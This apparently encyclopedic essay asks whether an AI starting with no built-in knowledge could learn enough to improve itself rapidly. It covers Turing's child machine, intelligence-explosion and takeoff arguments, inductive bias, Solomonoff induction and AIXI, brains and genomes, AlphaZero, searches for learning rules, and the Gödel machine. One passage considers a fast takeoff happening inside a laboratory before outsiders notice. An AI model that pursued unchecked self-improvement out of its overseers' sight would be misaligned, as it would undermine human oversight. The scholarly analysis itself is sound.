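# Can an AI that starts with no built-in knowledge learn enough to improve itself rapidly?

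## The question and its background

A blank learner is a machine with a rule for learning and no stored knowledge of the world. Some forecasts of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence assume that such a machine, or something close to it, could learn whatever it needed to improve itself. The idea of starting a machine with almost no knowledge is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) asked how anyone could write a program that would pass for a person in typed conversation, and estimated how much work it would take to write one by hand. He thought a billion binary digits would be enough, about half the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years, provided they never had to discard any work.

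### Turing's child machine

Turing proposed writing a much smaller program. He held that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. A programmer who reproduced only the state at birth could leave the rest to teaching, which Turing guessed would take about as much work as teaching a human child. How much programming this saves depends on how much a newborn mind already contains. Turing likened the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He called this a hope and offered no measurements to support it.

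Turing did not settle how much should be built into the machine. He wrote that it could be made as simple as possible, or given a complete system of logical inference with a store of propositions marked as established facts, conjectures, proved theorems or statements from an authority. He expected the first attempts to fail. The experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He thought it would be faster than evolution because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

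Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The machine would therefore also need instruction in some language. Turing had taught a few things to a small version of such a machine, but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

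### Self-improvement and takeoff

Turing's child machine would develop only as far as an adult mind. The statistician I. J. Good went further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

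The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved systems carry out the next round. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes it from ordinary self-improvement by requiring that the system get "better at getting better". As an example of the ordinary kind, Yampolskiy suggests that a program that speeds up other programs might gain 20% when first applied to its own code, 3% on the next pass, and nothing after a few more.

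A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days to months, while a slow takeoff takes years or decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the disagreement between people who expect a gradual rise and those who expect a rapid one. The first group argues that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, and only then dramatically, so everyone will have warning. The second argues that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research could squeeze years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory and before outsiders see much of it.

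Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something else, such as computing power for experiments. Their basic condition for progress that accelerates without any growth in outside inputs is

a + b × c > 1.

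Here *a* is the percentage by which the pace of discovery changes when the existing stock of algorithmic discoveries grows by 1%, *b* is the percentage by which it changes when AI becomes 1% more capable, and *c* is the gain in capability from 1% better algorithms. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone is well below 1, so the outcome depends on the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up discovery. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation from reported gains in engineers' productivity and find that this loop is not yet strong enough. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, but since the arrival of coding agents each point has raised it by about 9%. They add that the 9% figure has been rising.

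All of this concerns systems that already know a great deal, and so did Good's argument. The explosion he described starts from a machine that beats every human at everything. He thought the machine would probably be a large artificial neural network, that people would teach it much as they teach a child, and that it would need to be fluent in ordinary language to be taught quickly. In his account, this teaching comes before the explosion, but he gives no figure there for how long it lasts.

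Other writers put the starting point much lower. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI" for a system that improves itself by rewriting its own source code. The article on seed AI at LessWrong, an online forum, describes a program that would probably begin with minimal intelligence and pass human level after many rounds of rewriting, given "adequate starting conditions". A forecast depends largely on what those conditions are. If they amount to a short program and a fast computer, a takeoff could begin with a system that nobody had thought worth watching. If they include most of what engineers know about computers, somebody has to supply that knowledge or the system has to acquire it, and the forecast should include the time this takes. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson already disagreed about how much knowledge a takeoff needs in their 2008 debate.

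Learning time matters in later rounds too. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) models the process as a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and shows that the outcome depends heavily on the generation time, which is the time each round takes. If the generation time stays fixed, capability cannot approach infinity within a finite time, however large the improvement in each round. If every new system had to learn about the world from nothing, the generation time could not fall below the time needed for that learning. A system that inherited its predecessor's knowledge would avoid this limit, though it might face others.

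### What "no built-in program" can mean

People who speak of an AI with no built-in program may have any of three quite different machines in mind.

Taken literally, an AI with no built-in knowledge would be a machine with no program, and such a machine could not learn, because learning requires a rule for changing in response to data. Turing addressed a related puzzle: how can a learning machine change its own rules if those rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it? He answered that the basic rules stay fixed, while learning changes lesser rules with "only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. A learning machine therefore always has a starting program, meaning everything set before learning begins: the learning rule, the architecture (how the parts of the system fit together), the goal or reward, and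 any stored facts.

A blank learner, also called a *tabula rasa* (Latin for "blank slate"), starts with a program but no facts. It is the main case here because no system could start with less and still learn by itself, and because Turing's notebook is roughly this kind of learner. To make predictions at all, even a blank learner must prefer some explanations to others, a preference called inductive bias. For example, anyone who sees 2, 4, 6 and expects 8 has preferred one explanation to countless others that fit the same three numbers.

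The remaining possibility is a machine that has no workable learning rule and must first find one. It starts with a way to generate candidate programs and a test for telling better from worse. Evolution produced brains this way, and Yampolskiy describes a software version that goes through every possible string of source code up to some length and keeps one that provably improves the system. The method is certain to find a better program within that length if one exists, but the computation is far too long to carry out. He contrasts it with a system that has enough scientific competence to design and test its own replacement. Turing's hope of beating evolution also depended on competence. It relied on an experimenter who understood what had gone wrong, and that understanding is prior knowledge even if the machine itself has none of it.

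### What a learner has to acquire

A learner needs a world model to do anything on purpose. A world model is the learned knowledge it uses to predict events and the results of its own actions. A toddler who knows that a cup pushed off the table will fall has a small part of one. An AI trying to make its successor run faster needs a world model that covers processors, compilers and the behavior of large programs.

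A system can gain knowledge in three ways. In derivation, it computes new conclusions from what it already holds, without new observations. In experiment, it acts on the world, or on a computer system, and observes what follows. In learning from others, it takes knowledge from people or machines that already have it, through text, teaching, imitation or copying. Turing's "education" is learning from others, and much of his "other experience" would count as experiment. His built-in system of logic would have performed derivation.

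Which channel an AI can learn from depends on the kind of knowledge. Computation alone can reveal universal structure, the regularities that turn up in many kinds of data. Repetition is one example. Someone who looks for repeats can find the pattern in wallpaper, even if they have never seen wallpaper before, and the chorus in a song. Other facts are contingent, meaning they could have been otherwise, and learning them takes observation or someone to ask. A visitor to Japan, for instance, has to look or ask to find out which side of the road people drive on. The mass of the electron and the layout of a particular chip are also contingent, and an AI needs such facts to improve its own hardware.

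### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) asked why half a century of trying had not produced Turing's child machine, even though he estimated that raising one would take less than 1% of the effort of writing an adult mind by hand. Many researchers had concluded that the project was a mistake, and they called the belief that a machine could go on improving itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Every learning program so far had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. Hall accepted that record and asked whether it holds for all possible machines or only for the ones that people had built.

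Hall used "universality" for the level of ability, if there is one, at which a program can improve itself without limit. This differs from the ability to build an equally capable AI. People might build an AI equal to themselves, and that AI might build another equal to itself, and so on forever with no improvement. Universality also differs from speed. Hall assumed that hardware would keep improving at its old rate, so that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second and do a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, but there might still be ideas it would never reach.

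The case against universality starts with the limits of animal learning. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but chimpanzees will never create even a chimp-level AI. Humans learn a great deal in childhood, in fixed phases, then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world, and none has gone into runaway self-improvement.

Self-improvement was already one of the seven topics listed in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the meeting that gave AI its name. According to Hall, the programs that followed either learned from experience but only within an area their designers had marked out, or were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them. AM and Eurisko, two discovery programs by Douglas Lenat, came closest to the kind of learning people wanted, but they also stalled.

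A more theoretical argument, from inductive bias, is that a learner gets results quickly by strongly favoring some explanations. The stronger this preference, the fewer things it can learn and the more likely it is to get stuck on an answer that is better than similar ones but not the best. A learner with weak preferences avoids this but cannot handle large problems. So no usable learner can be universal.

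As evidence on the other side, Hall cited algorithmic probability, Ray Solomonoff's mathematical scheme for prediction, which provably finds any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but there seems to be no barrier to better and better approximations. Hall took this to rule out any theorem showing that learning machines must stop at some fixed level. He called the result only suggestive, which is fair, since approximations can improve forever and still be hopelessly slow.

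Hall used evolution as a working example. Each new structure that evolution builds enlarges the space it must search next, which is the same problem that stopped the AI programs. Yet evolution went beyond single-celled life, so Hall concluded that some technique must keep the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might one day borrow it. He did not claim to know what the technique was. He drew further support from living cells, which reproduce themselves although no engineered factory can; from the gulf between human technology and that of chimpanzees and Neanderthals; and from the feeling many people have that they could learn anything given enough time.

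Hall was most persuaded by an argument about science. Any one scientist has a slow memory, a fixed stock of prejudices and a limited lifespan. The scientific community has none of these limits, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. It has even overruled inborn intuitions, such as the one that the ground is flat and still. Hall also used this argument to answer the objection from inductive bias. Individuals often have the wrong bias and never see past it, but a community contains many biases, and eventually someone's fits the part of reality being studied. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, so Hall concluded that universality is possible.

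He drew a reassuring conclusion about takeoff. He thought the average human mind may lie just below the threshold, since only about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. AI would therefore have to pass ordinary human level and reach that of research scientists, and there would have to be a community of such systems, before each improvement could lead to further ones without limit. People need years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field, and turning a theory of mind into working software would take more years. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers".

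The prediction about jobs has not held up well, since Ord counts helping to write the code of new AI systems among the things that AI already does. Hall's requirement of a community also looks like less of an obstacle than it did in his paper because, as Yampolskiy notes, software is easy to copy. Only the first research-level system needs years of schooling, and after that a community needs only more computers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists division of labor among many AI systems as one of three routes to recursive improvement, along with better designs and better data. But Hall's reply to the problem of bias depended on scientists who differ from one another, and a thousand copies of one system share the same bias. Somebody would have to give the copies different training or experience, which again takes time.

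Hall's threshold may also be in the wrong place. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that improvement begins to amplify itself when each gain in research ability brings enough further progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work, and that this can't be tied to a particular level of intelligence. A less intelligent system working on easier problems could therefore reach this point when a more intelligent one working on very hard problems would not. Turing had made a similar comparison with an atomic pile, where the disturbance from one incoming neutron dies away if the pile is small but grows if it is large enough. He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" with ideas.

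Hall's best example, the scientific community, has a further weakness when applied to an AI that starts with no built-in knowledge. Each scientist starts with a brain that evolution shaped and with access to knowledge that other people recorded, and the community has needed centuries of experiments to learn what it now knows. If Hall is right about science, there may be no limit to what a community of learners can come to know, but it remains an open question how long they would take to learn it if they started with no knowledge.

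## How much must be built in before learning can start

A machine without a learning rule could record everything its sensors pick up and still behave the same way in its millionth hour as in its first. Even with a learning rule, it won't improve unless the rule includes an inductive bias.

### Why a learner needs a bias

Tom Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) considers a learner that keeps every rule that fits its examples and favors none of them. Suppose it is learning to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and is shown a kind it has never seen. For each remaining rule that labels the new kind edible, there is another that labels it poisonous and is otherwise identical. The rules split evenly, so the learner can label only the kinds it has already been taught.

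The same thing happens with a short string of bits. A machine starts by treating all 512 strings of nine bits as equally likely, then sees 010101. Eight of the strings start that way. Four of them continue with 0 and four with 1, so the machine gives each a probability of one half. If the next bit is 0, four strings remain, and they again split evenly. With longer strings, the machine could see a million perfect alternations and still give 0 and 1 equal probability.

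David Wolpert proved a general version, the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with someone who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule gets all three days right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, so expecting tomorrow to be like today works no better than expecting the opposite.

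Wolpert's theorem extends this to learners that classify new cases from labeled examples. If every possible labeling of the cases has equal weight, all learners have the same expected error on cases outside their training data. Wolpert leaves out the training cases because a learner's ability to reproduce them is usually not of interest and could mislead, as he explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

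The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly. Giving every labeling equal weight amounts to assuming a random universe in which learning is impossible, so all learners do equally badly there. Wolpert agreed that some algorithms do better than others in practice, but he asked their users for a formal reason to believe that real problems suit those algorithms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must justify his equal weights too, and has not done so. They keep a weaker result that needs no weights. Any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. So whatever program a blank learner starts with, there are some learnable things that it cannot learn.

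The bias may not need to be very specific, though. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Fewer than one random string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more, yet the real datasets they examined compress heavily. They also turned tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks generalized even though the images had no spatial structure. Untrained language models with random weights also preferred simple continuations of number sequences.

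These results suggest that a learner can start with one general bias toward simplicity instead of a separate bias for each subject. Researchers spent decades selecting the architectures that have this bias, so the results don't show that it arises without design effort. A preference for simple explanations also can't supply facts that could have been otherwise.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take as input both data and a model, which is the class of explanations to consider. The user picks the model for the problem at hand, and the mathematical guarantees hold relative to that choice. A system learning alone has no user, so its starting program must contain either the model or a way to choose one. Goldblum and colleagues find that a program can choose by trying many learning algorithms and keeping the one that does best on held-out data, and that it loses little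 by trying so many.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's scheme, which Hall used as evidence that learning machines need not stop at a fixed level, turns the preference for simplicity into an exact rule. In the simplest case, where each program prints a definite string of bits, it works as follows:

1. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and write the programs as strings of bits.
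2. Give a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. After each observation, drop every program whose output disagrees with it.
4. To find the probability that the next bit is 1, add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 1 and divide by the total remaining weight.

Suppose only two programs still match the data. One is 10 bits long and prints 1 next, and the other is 13 bits long and prints 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of eight to one, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9. After 010101, a program that repeats "01" outweighs most other matching programs, which are longer because they have to store the irregular endings they print. In a noisy environment, the programs output probabilities, and we multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave to the actual observation.

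It matters that no program starts with zero weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of someone who wants to know what fraction of ravens are black and spreads belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1. This seemingly neutral choice gives any single value, including exactly 1, a probability of zero, so even after seeing a million black ravens and no others, the observer is still certain that some raven is not black. Solomonoff's weights avoid this by giving a positive share to every value that a program can compute.

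Solomonoff also proved how quickly the method learns. Let μ be the true environment, K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and M Solomonoff's predictor. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) states the bound for a stream of bits as

E[ Σ (M(next bit is 1) − μ(next bit is 1))² ] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

where the sum runs over all time steps and E is the average over what μ might produce. For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, the total can't exceed about 347, even if the predictor runs forever. An error of 0.5 in a probability adds 0.25 to the total, so on average the predictor can be that far off fewer than 1,400 times.

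The bound follows from the weights. Since μ is in the mixture, M gives any string of observations at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. The natural logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to M's is therefore at most K(μ) × ln 2. A prediction that is off by *d* adds at least 2*d*² to this logarithm on average, so the squared errors add up to at most half of K(μ) × ln 2 on average. When the environment is deterministic, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives a matching bound on the total probability placed on wrong bits. For a sequence with a *k*-bit description, this total is at most *k* × ln 2 plus a constant, or about 693 plus the constant for 1,000 bits.

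A blank learner could thus, in principle, learn from very little data. But K(μ) covers everything that affects the observations, including contingent facts. A megabyte of facts that no shorter program can produce adds eight million bits, which raises the limit on squared error by about 2.8 million. The bound also doesn't cover computing time, where the method fails completely.

To carry out step 3, a computer must work out what every program prints. Some programs run for a very long time before they print the next bit, and others never print it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually finish, so any time limit may cut off a program that matters. If a computer keeps running more programs for longer, its estimates will approach the right answer, but it has no general way to determine how close they are. *On the Computability of Solomonoff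 Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls a quantity "limit computable" if an ordinary computer can approach it in this way.

### AIXI and bad priors

In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor, which only observes and predicts, to an agent called AIXI, which also acts and receives rewards. AIXI considers every program that could be its environment. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, as before, and reduces the weight of programs that fit its history badly. For each possible action, it calculates the expected total future reward, averaged over the weighted programs, assuming that it also chooses its later actions optimally. It takes the action with the highest total, observes the result and repeats the calculation.

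AIXI is even further from a usable program than Solomonoff's predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that it is not limit computable, although a version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward is limit computable. A blank learner would face a more important problem even with unlimited computing power.

The choice of universal computer in step 1 sets the prior, meaning the starting weights, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. This hardly matters for prediction. Any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing computers adds at most a constant to the number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such guarantee.

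Their clearest example is the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, this prior gives about half the starting weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward forever after a single departure from it. An agent with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects at least a small reward for doing so. While it obeys, its observations fit the punishing world as well as the ordinary one, so no evidence lowers the probability it assigns to the punishing world. If the policy is to predict only every third bit correctly in a game that rewards correct predictions, AIXI with this prior will keep getting a third of them right, which is worse than random guessing.

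Such priors can meet a requirement that the computer behind them be able to imitate an ordinary one with a short translation program. Leike and Hutter calculate that the translation takes only about 10 bits for a dogmatic prior whose agent obeys whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. Requiring short translations in both directions doesn't settle the matter either, since someone still has to choose which computer counts as ordinary.

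Another of their constructions, the indifference prior, makes all actions look equally good to an AIXI with a fixed lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" under which AIXI*tl*, a version with limits on time and program length, takes no action at all.

The cause is a lack of exploration. An agent that values early rewards has to act on its prior before it has learned much, and it never observes the results of the actions it avoids because of that prior. Designers can add exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks one explanation at random, according to its current weights, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter describe an agent, BayesExp, that eventually overcomes any of these priors in a certain average sense, but it must sometimes try actions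 that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

These results show that more experience does not always correct a bad prior when the learner's own choices determine what it experiences. Nobody would install a dogmatic prior on purpose, and the results do not show that a prior chosen in good faith would behave like one.

### What a short program costs

No one can run Solomonoff's method, and Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) shows that no short, practical program can do nearly as well. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by repeatedly having it predict the next bit and writing down the opposite. The predictor gets every bit wrong, yet the program for this sequence is barely longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor plus an instruction to reverse the answer.

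A predictor that eventually masters every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits must therefore be roughly *n* bits long itself. Legg also shows that a program only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough. His predictor stores the number of programs of up to *n* bits that go on printing forever, which no general procedure can compute. This number is an unusual kind of prior knowledge, because it is a mathematical fact that the learner could not get by watching the sequence. Legg also proves that when *n* is above some level, which he puts on the order of 1,000 bits, no one can prove that any particular predictor has this ability, so very general predictors would have to be found by trial and error.

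The result is less damaging than it sounds because the difficult sequences take a huge amount of computation to produce. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor eventually learns every sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute, which covers any sequence that a practical machine could generate. After seeing *n* bits, this predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each and uses the first one whose output matches the bits seen so far. After 100 bits, that takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, far too many for any computer anyone could build.

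A learner does not strictly need a long starting program to learn the kinds of regularity that real machines might produce. Built-in structure saves computing time by steering the learner toward programs worth trying. How much built-in structure an otherwise blank learner needs depends on how much computing it can do and how closely its bias fits its surroundings.

Training can also produce an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trains neural networks to predict the output of random programs run on a universal computer, which exposes them to a very wide range of computable patterns. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) analyze how much such an approximation loses. They define η as the number of bits by which its total expected loss exceeds the ideal. The extra squared error is only of the order of η when averaged over environments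 according to their starting weights, but it can be of the order of η × 2^K(μ) in a single environment μ, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of μ. If η is a thousandth of a bit and the environment takes 30 bits to describe, that is about a million, apart from a constant factor. Such a learner can therefore predict very well on average and still fail badly in a rare environment. Li and Teng recommend adding training data for rare but important environments, which requires somebody to know which ones are important.

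### Genomes, brains and training code

Brains offer a practical example of a compact starting program. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome takes about 775 megabytes without compression. This is an upper limit on how much information the genome holds about the brain, because much of it concerns other organs or the general running of cells, and some of it may do nothing.

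The human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Anthony Zador (2019) calculated how much information a full list of these connections would take. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so naming the target of every synapse takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the human genome can hold.

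Language models have a similar gap between the size of their code and the size of what they learn. nanoGPT, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines the language model GPT-2 in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which take up about 500 megabytes at four bytes each.

| Item | Approximate size |
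|---|---|
| nanoGPT's model and training code | 30 kilobytes |
| Human genome, uncompressed | 775 megabytes |
| Weights of GPT-3 (175 billion, at two bytes each) | 350 gigabytes |
| Wiring list of a human brain | 460 terabytes |

A starting program can be far smaller than the system that grows out of it. But the sizes in the table leave out much of what these programs depend on. nanoGPT relies on large software libraries, and the model it trains gets its knowledge from billions of words that people wrote. A genome needs a living cell to read it, and a human also needs parents. A small program can also be hard to find, since a thirty-kilobyte file can record the result of decades of research.

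A brain can have built-in structure even if the genome is small. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity a "genomic bottleneck" and argues that evolution gets around it by storing rules for growing circuits rather than a list of every connection. A rule such as "connect to your neighbors in this pattern" can wire up millions of neurons. He points out that many animals can do a great deal soon after birth, before they have had time to learn it, and concludes that most animal behavior comes from wiring specified by the genome. In his view, training an artificial network corresponds to both evolution and learning within one lifetime.

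*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an article on an online forum, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. It argues that the genome lays out large modules, and that the modules learn almost everything they do. Its best evidence is a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted ferrets' visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed the features of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than normal. This is good evidence that one learning method serves more than one sense, but it does not show how much evolution had already tuned that method or other parts of the brain, so it does not explain Zador's examples of newborn animals.

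### What AlphaZero started with

A similar dispute arose over AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind described it as starting *tabula rasa*. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus went through what DeepMind had built into AlphaZero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Both programs started with the rules of the game and with Monte Carlo tree search, a method of looking ahead by exploring the more promising lines of play. Their convolutional layers, a network design borrowed from computer vision, built in the assumption that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears on the board. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game.

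Marcus concluded that the systems were evidence for innate structure and that AI would need more of it. He suggested that this structure include ways to represent objects, places and causes.

The reply is that the parts on his list are small and general. Tree search works for any game whose moves a program can simulate, and convolution suits many kinds of data laid out on a grid. AlphaZero dropped the assumption about rotations and reflections, which does not hold in chess. DeepMind's later program MuZero planned its moves with a model it had learned instead of a copy of the rules. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from the history of AI that general methods of search and learning, given more computing power, keep overtaking systems with built-in human knowledge of a subject.

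Marcus was right that AlphaZero's starting program contained more than a bare learning rule, and the reply is right that nothing on his list is advice about how to play well. But the rules of chess matter more than their length suggests, because they describe the game completely and without error. An AI trying to improve its own hardware and software has no such rules unless somebody provides them or it works them out.

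### Searching for the learning rule

All of these systems began with a learning rule that worked. A machine that lacks one must search for it, and evolution is the only process known to have found one without a designer. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) estimated that repeating a billion years of nervous-system evolution on a computer within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending mainly on how much detail the simulated neurons need. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put the total at about 10⁴¹ operations. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, about the speed of the first exascale supercomputers, that would take roughly three quadrillion years. These figures cover only the nervous systems, not the computation needed to simulate the world they lived in.

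Engineers might need far less search than evolution did, because evolution was not directed at intelligence and most of its search went into other things. They might also need more, because evolution may have been lucky on Earth. Bostrom notes that intelligent observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, even if it fails on nearly all others, so we can infer little from human existence about how lucky the search had to be.

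*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a smaller search that began with empty programs and a set of basic mathematical operations. Each candidate program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. The search repeatedly copied the better candidates with random changes and scored the copies on small tasks, such as telling two kinds of image apart. It rediscovered linear models and then small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. But even on easy problems, good algorithms could be as rare as one candidate in a trillion.

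*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that got much further by starting with more built in. The researchers were looking for a rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A second network, the meta-network, receives a record of an agent's actions, predictions and rewards and outputs targets for the agent to move toward. Some of the agent's predictions have no assigned meaning, so the meta-network can learn how to use them. Many agents learn under this rule in many environments at once. The researchers then use gradient descent to adjust the meta-network so that the agents it trains earn more reward.

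The search on 57 Atari video games produced a rule that beat all existing ones on those games, including the rule behind MuZero. It also outperformed several leading hand-designed methods on harder tests that were not used in the search. A search across 103 environments produced a rule that did even better on unfamiliar tasks. An agent that uses such a rule still starts with untrained weights and has to learn each game for itself, but it learns by a rule that no person wrote.

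The researchers had to supply a great deal, including neural networks, gradient descent, the form of the meta-network and dozens of human-designed games with scores to aim for. AutoML-Zero started with much less, and it mostly rediscovered machine learning methods that had been in textbooks for decades.

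## What a system must know to improve itself

A system with a good learning rule may still be unable to improve itself. To make its own software run twice as fast, for example, it has to know which part of the code takes the most time, what other code would give the same results, and how its processor would run the replacement. To grow beyond its present computers, it also needs someone to make the chips, supply the electricity and pay for both. The table lists the knowledge that self-improvement requires and what each channel can contribute.

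| What the system must know | Derivation | Experiment | Learning from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, mathematics and programming | Theorems and algorithms, given rules of inference and a definition of the programming language | Running programs and checking their output | Textbooks and existing code |
| Its own code and learning rule | What the code will do, if the system can read it | Changing one part and observing the effect | Its designers' notes |
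| Which training methods work in practice | Some guidance from theory | Training runs, the main source | Research papers and laboratory records |
| The hardware it runs on | Consequences of a known specification | Timing operations and testing memory | Manuals and chip designs |
| Chips, energy, money and people, for growth beyond its present computers | Plans based on facts it already has | Building, buying and trading, at the pace of the outside world | Engineers, suppliers and published records |

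A system can derive more of the top row than of any other. If it knows the rules of logic, it can prove that sorting a long list by comparing pairs of items takes at least a certain number of comparisons. It cannot derive that Python marks blocks of code by indentation, because Python's designer could have chosen brackets. If the system is a neural network, reading its own code is also of limited help, because most of its behavior depends on its weights, which nobody can interpret just by reading them.

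Researchers learn about training methods mostly by trying them. *AI self-improvement is possible*, a 2023 post on an online forum, lists five ways one part of a system could manage a neural network in another part: adjust settings such as the learning rate, change which parts connect to which, change the targets the network learns toward, write its weights directly, or give it tools such as a database. The post reported that networks trained to adjust the settings had not done better than Adam, a standard training method that uses simple formulas. Oh and colleagues later had more success searching for a learning rule. Both results came from training runs and could not have been predicted by proof.

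### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the most rigorous design for a self-improving program. The program may rewrite any of its own software, but only after it proves that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

The machine starts with two programs that share its time. One is an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, that deals with the outside world. The other is a proof searcher, which works like this:

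1. It runs many short programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only in permitted ways, chiefly by adding an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) or by applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so no invalid step can get in.
2. Along with the proof, such a program writes a candidate for the machine's new software. This can be a small patch or a complete replacement.
3. The searcher checks whether the proof has reached the required conclusion, u(switch at time *t*) > u(do not switch at time *t*), where u is the utility, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
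4. If the proof has reached it and time *t* has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the candidate at time *t*. The candidate can replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both. Otherwise the search goes on.

If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that adopting the candidate now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, but it is optimal only relative to the machine's axioms, utility function and way of searching.

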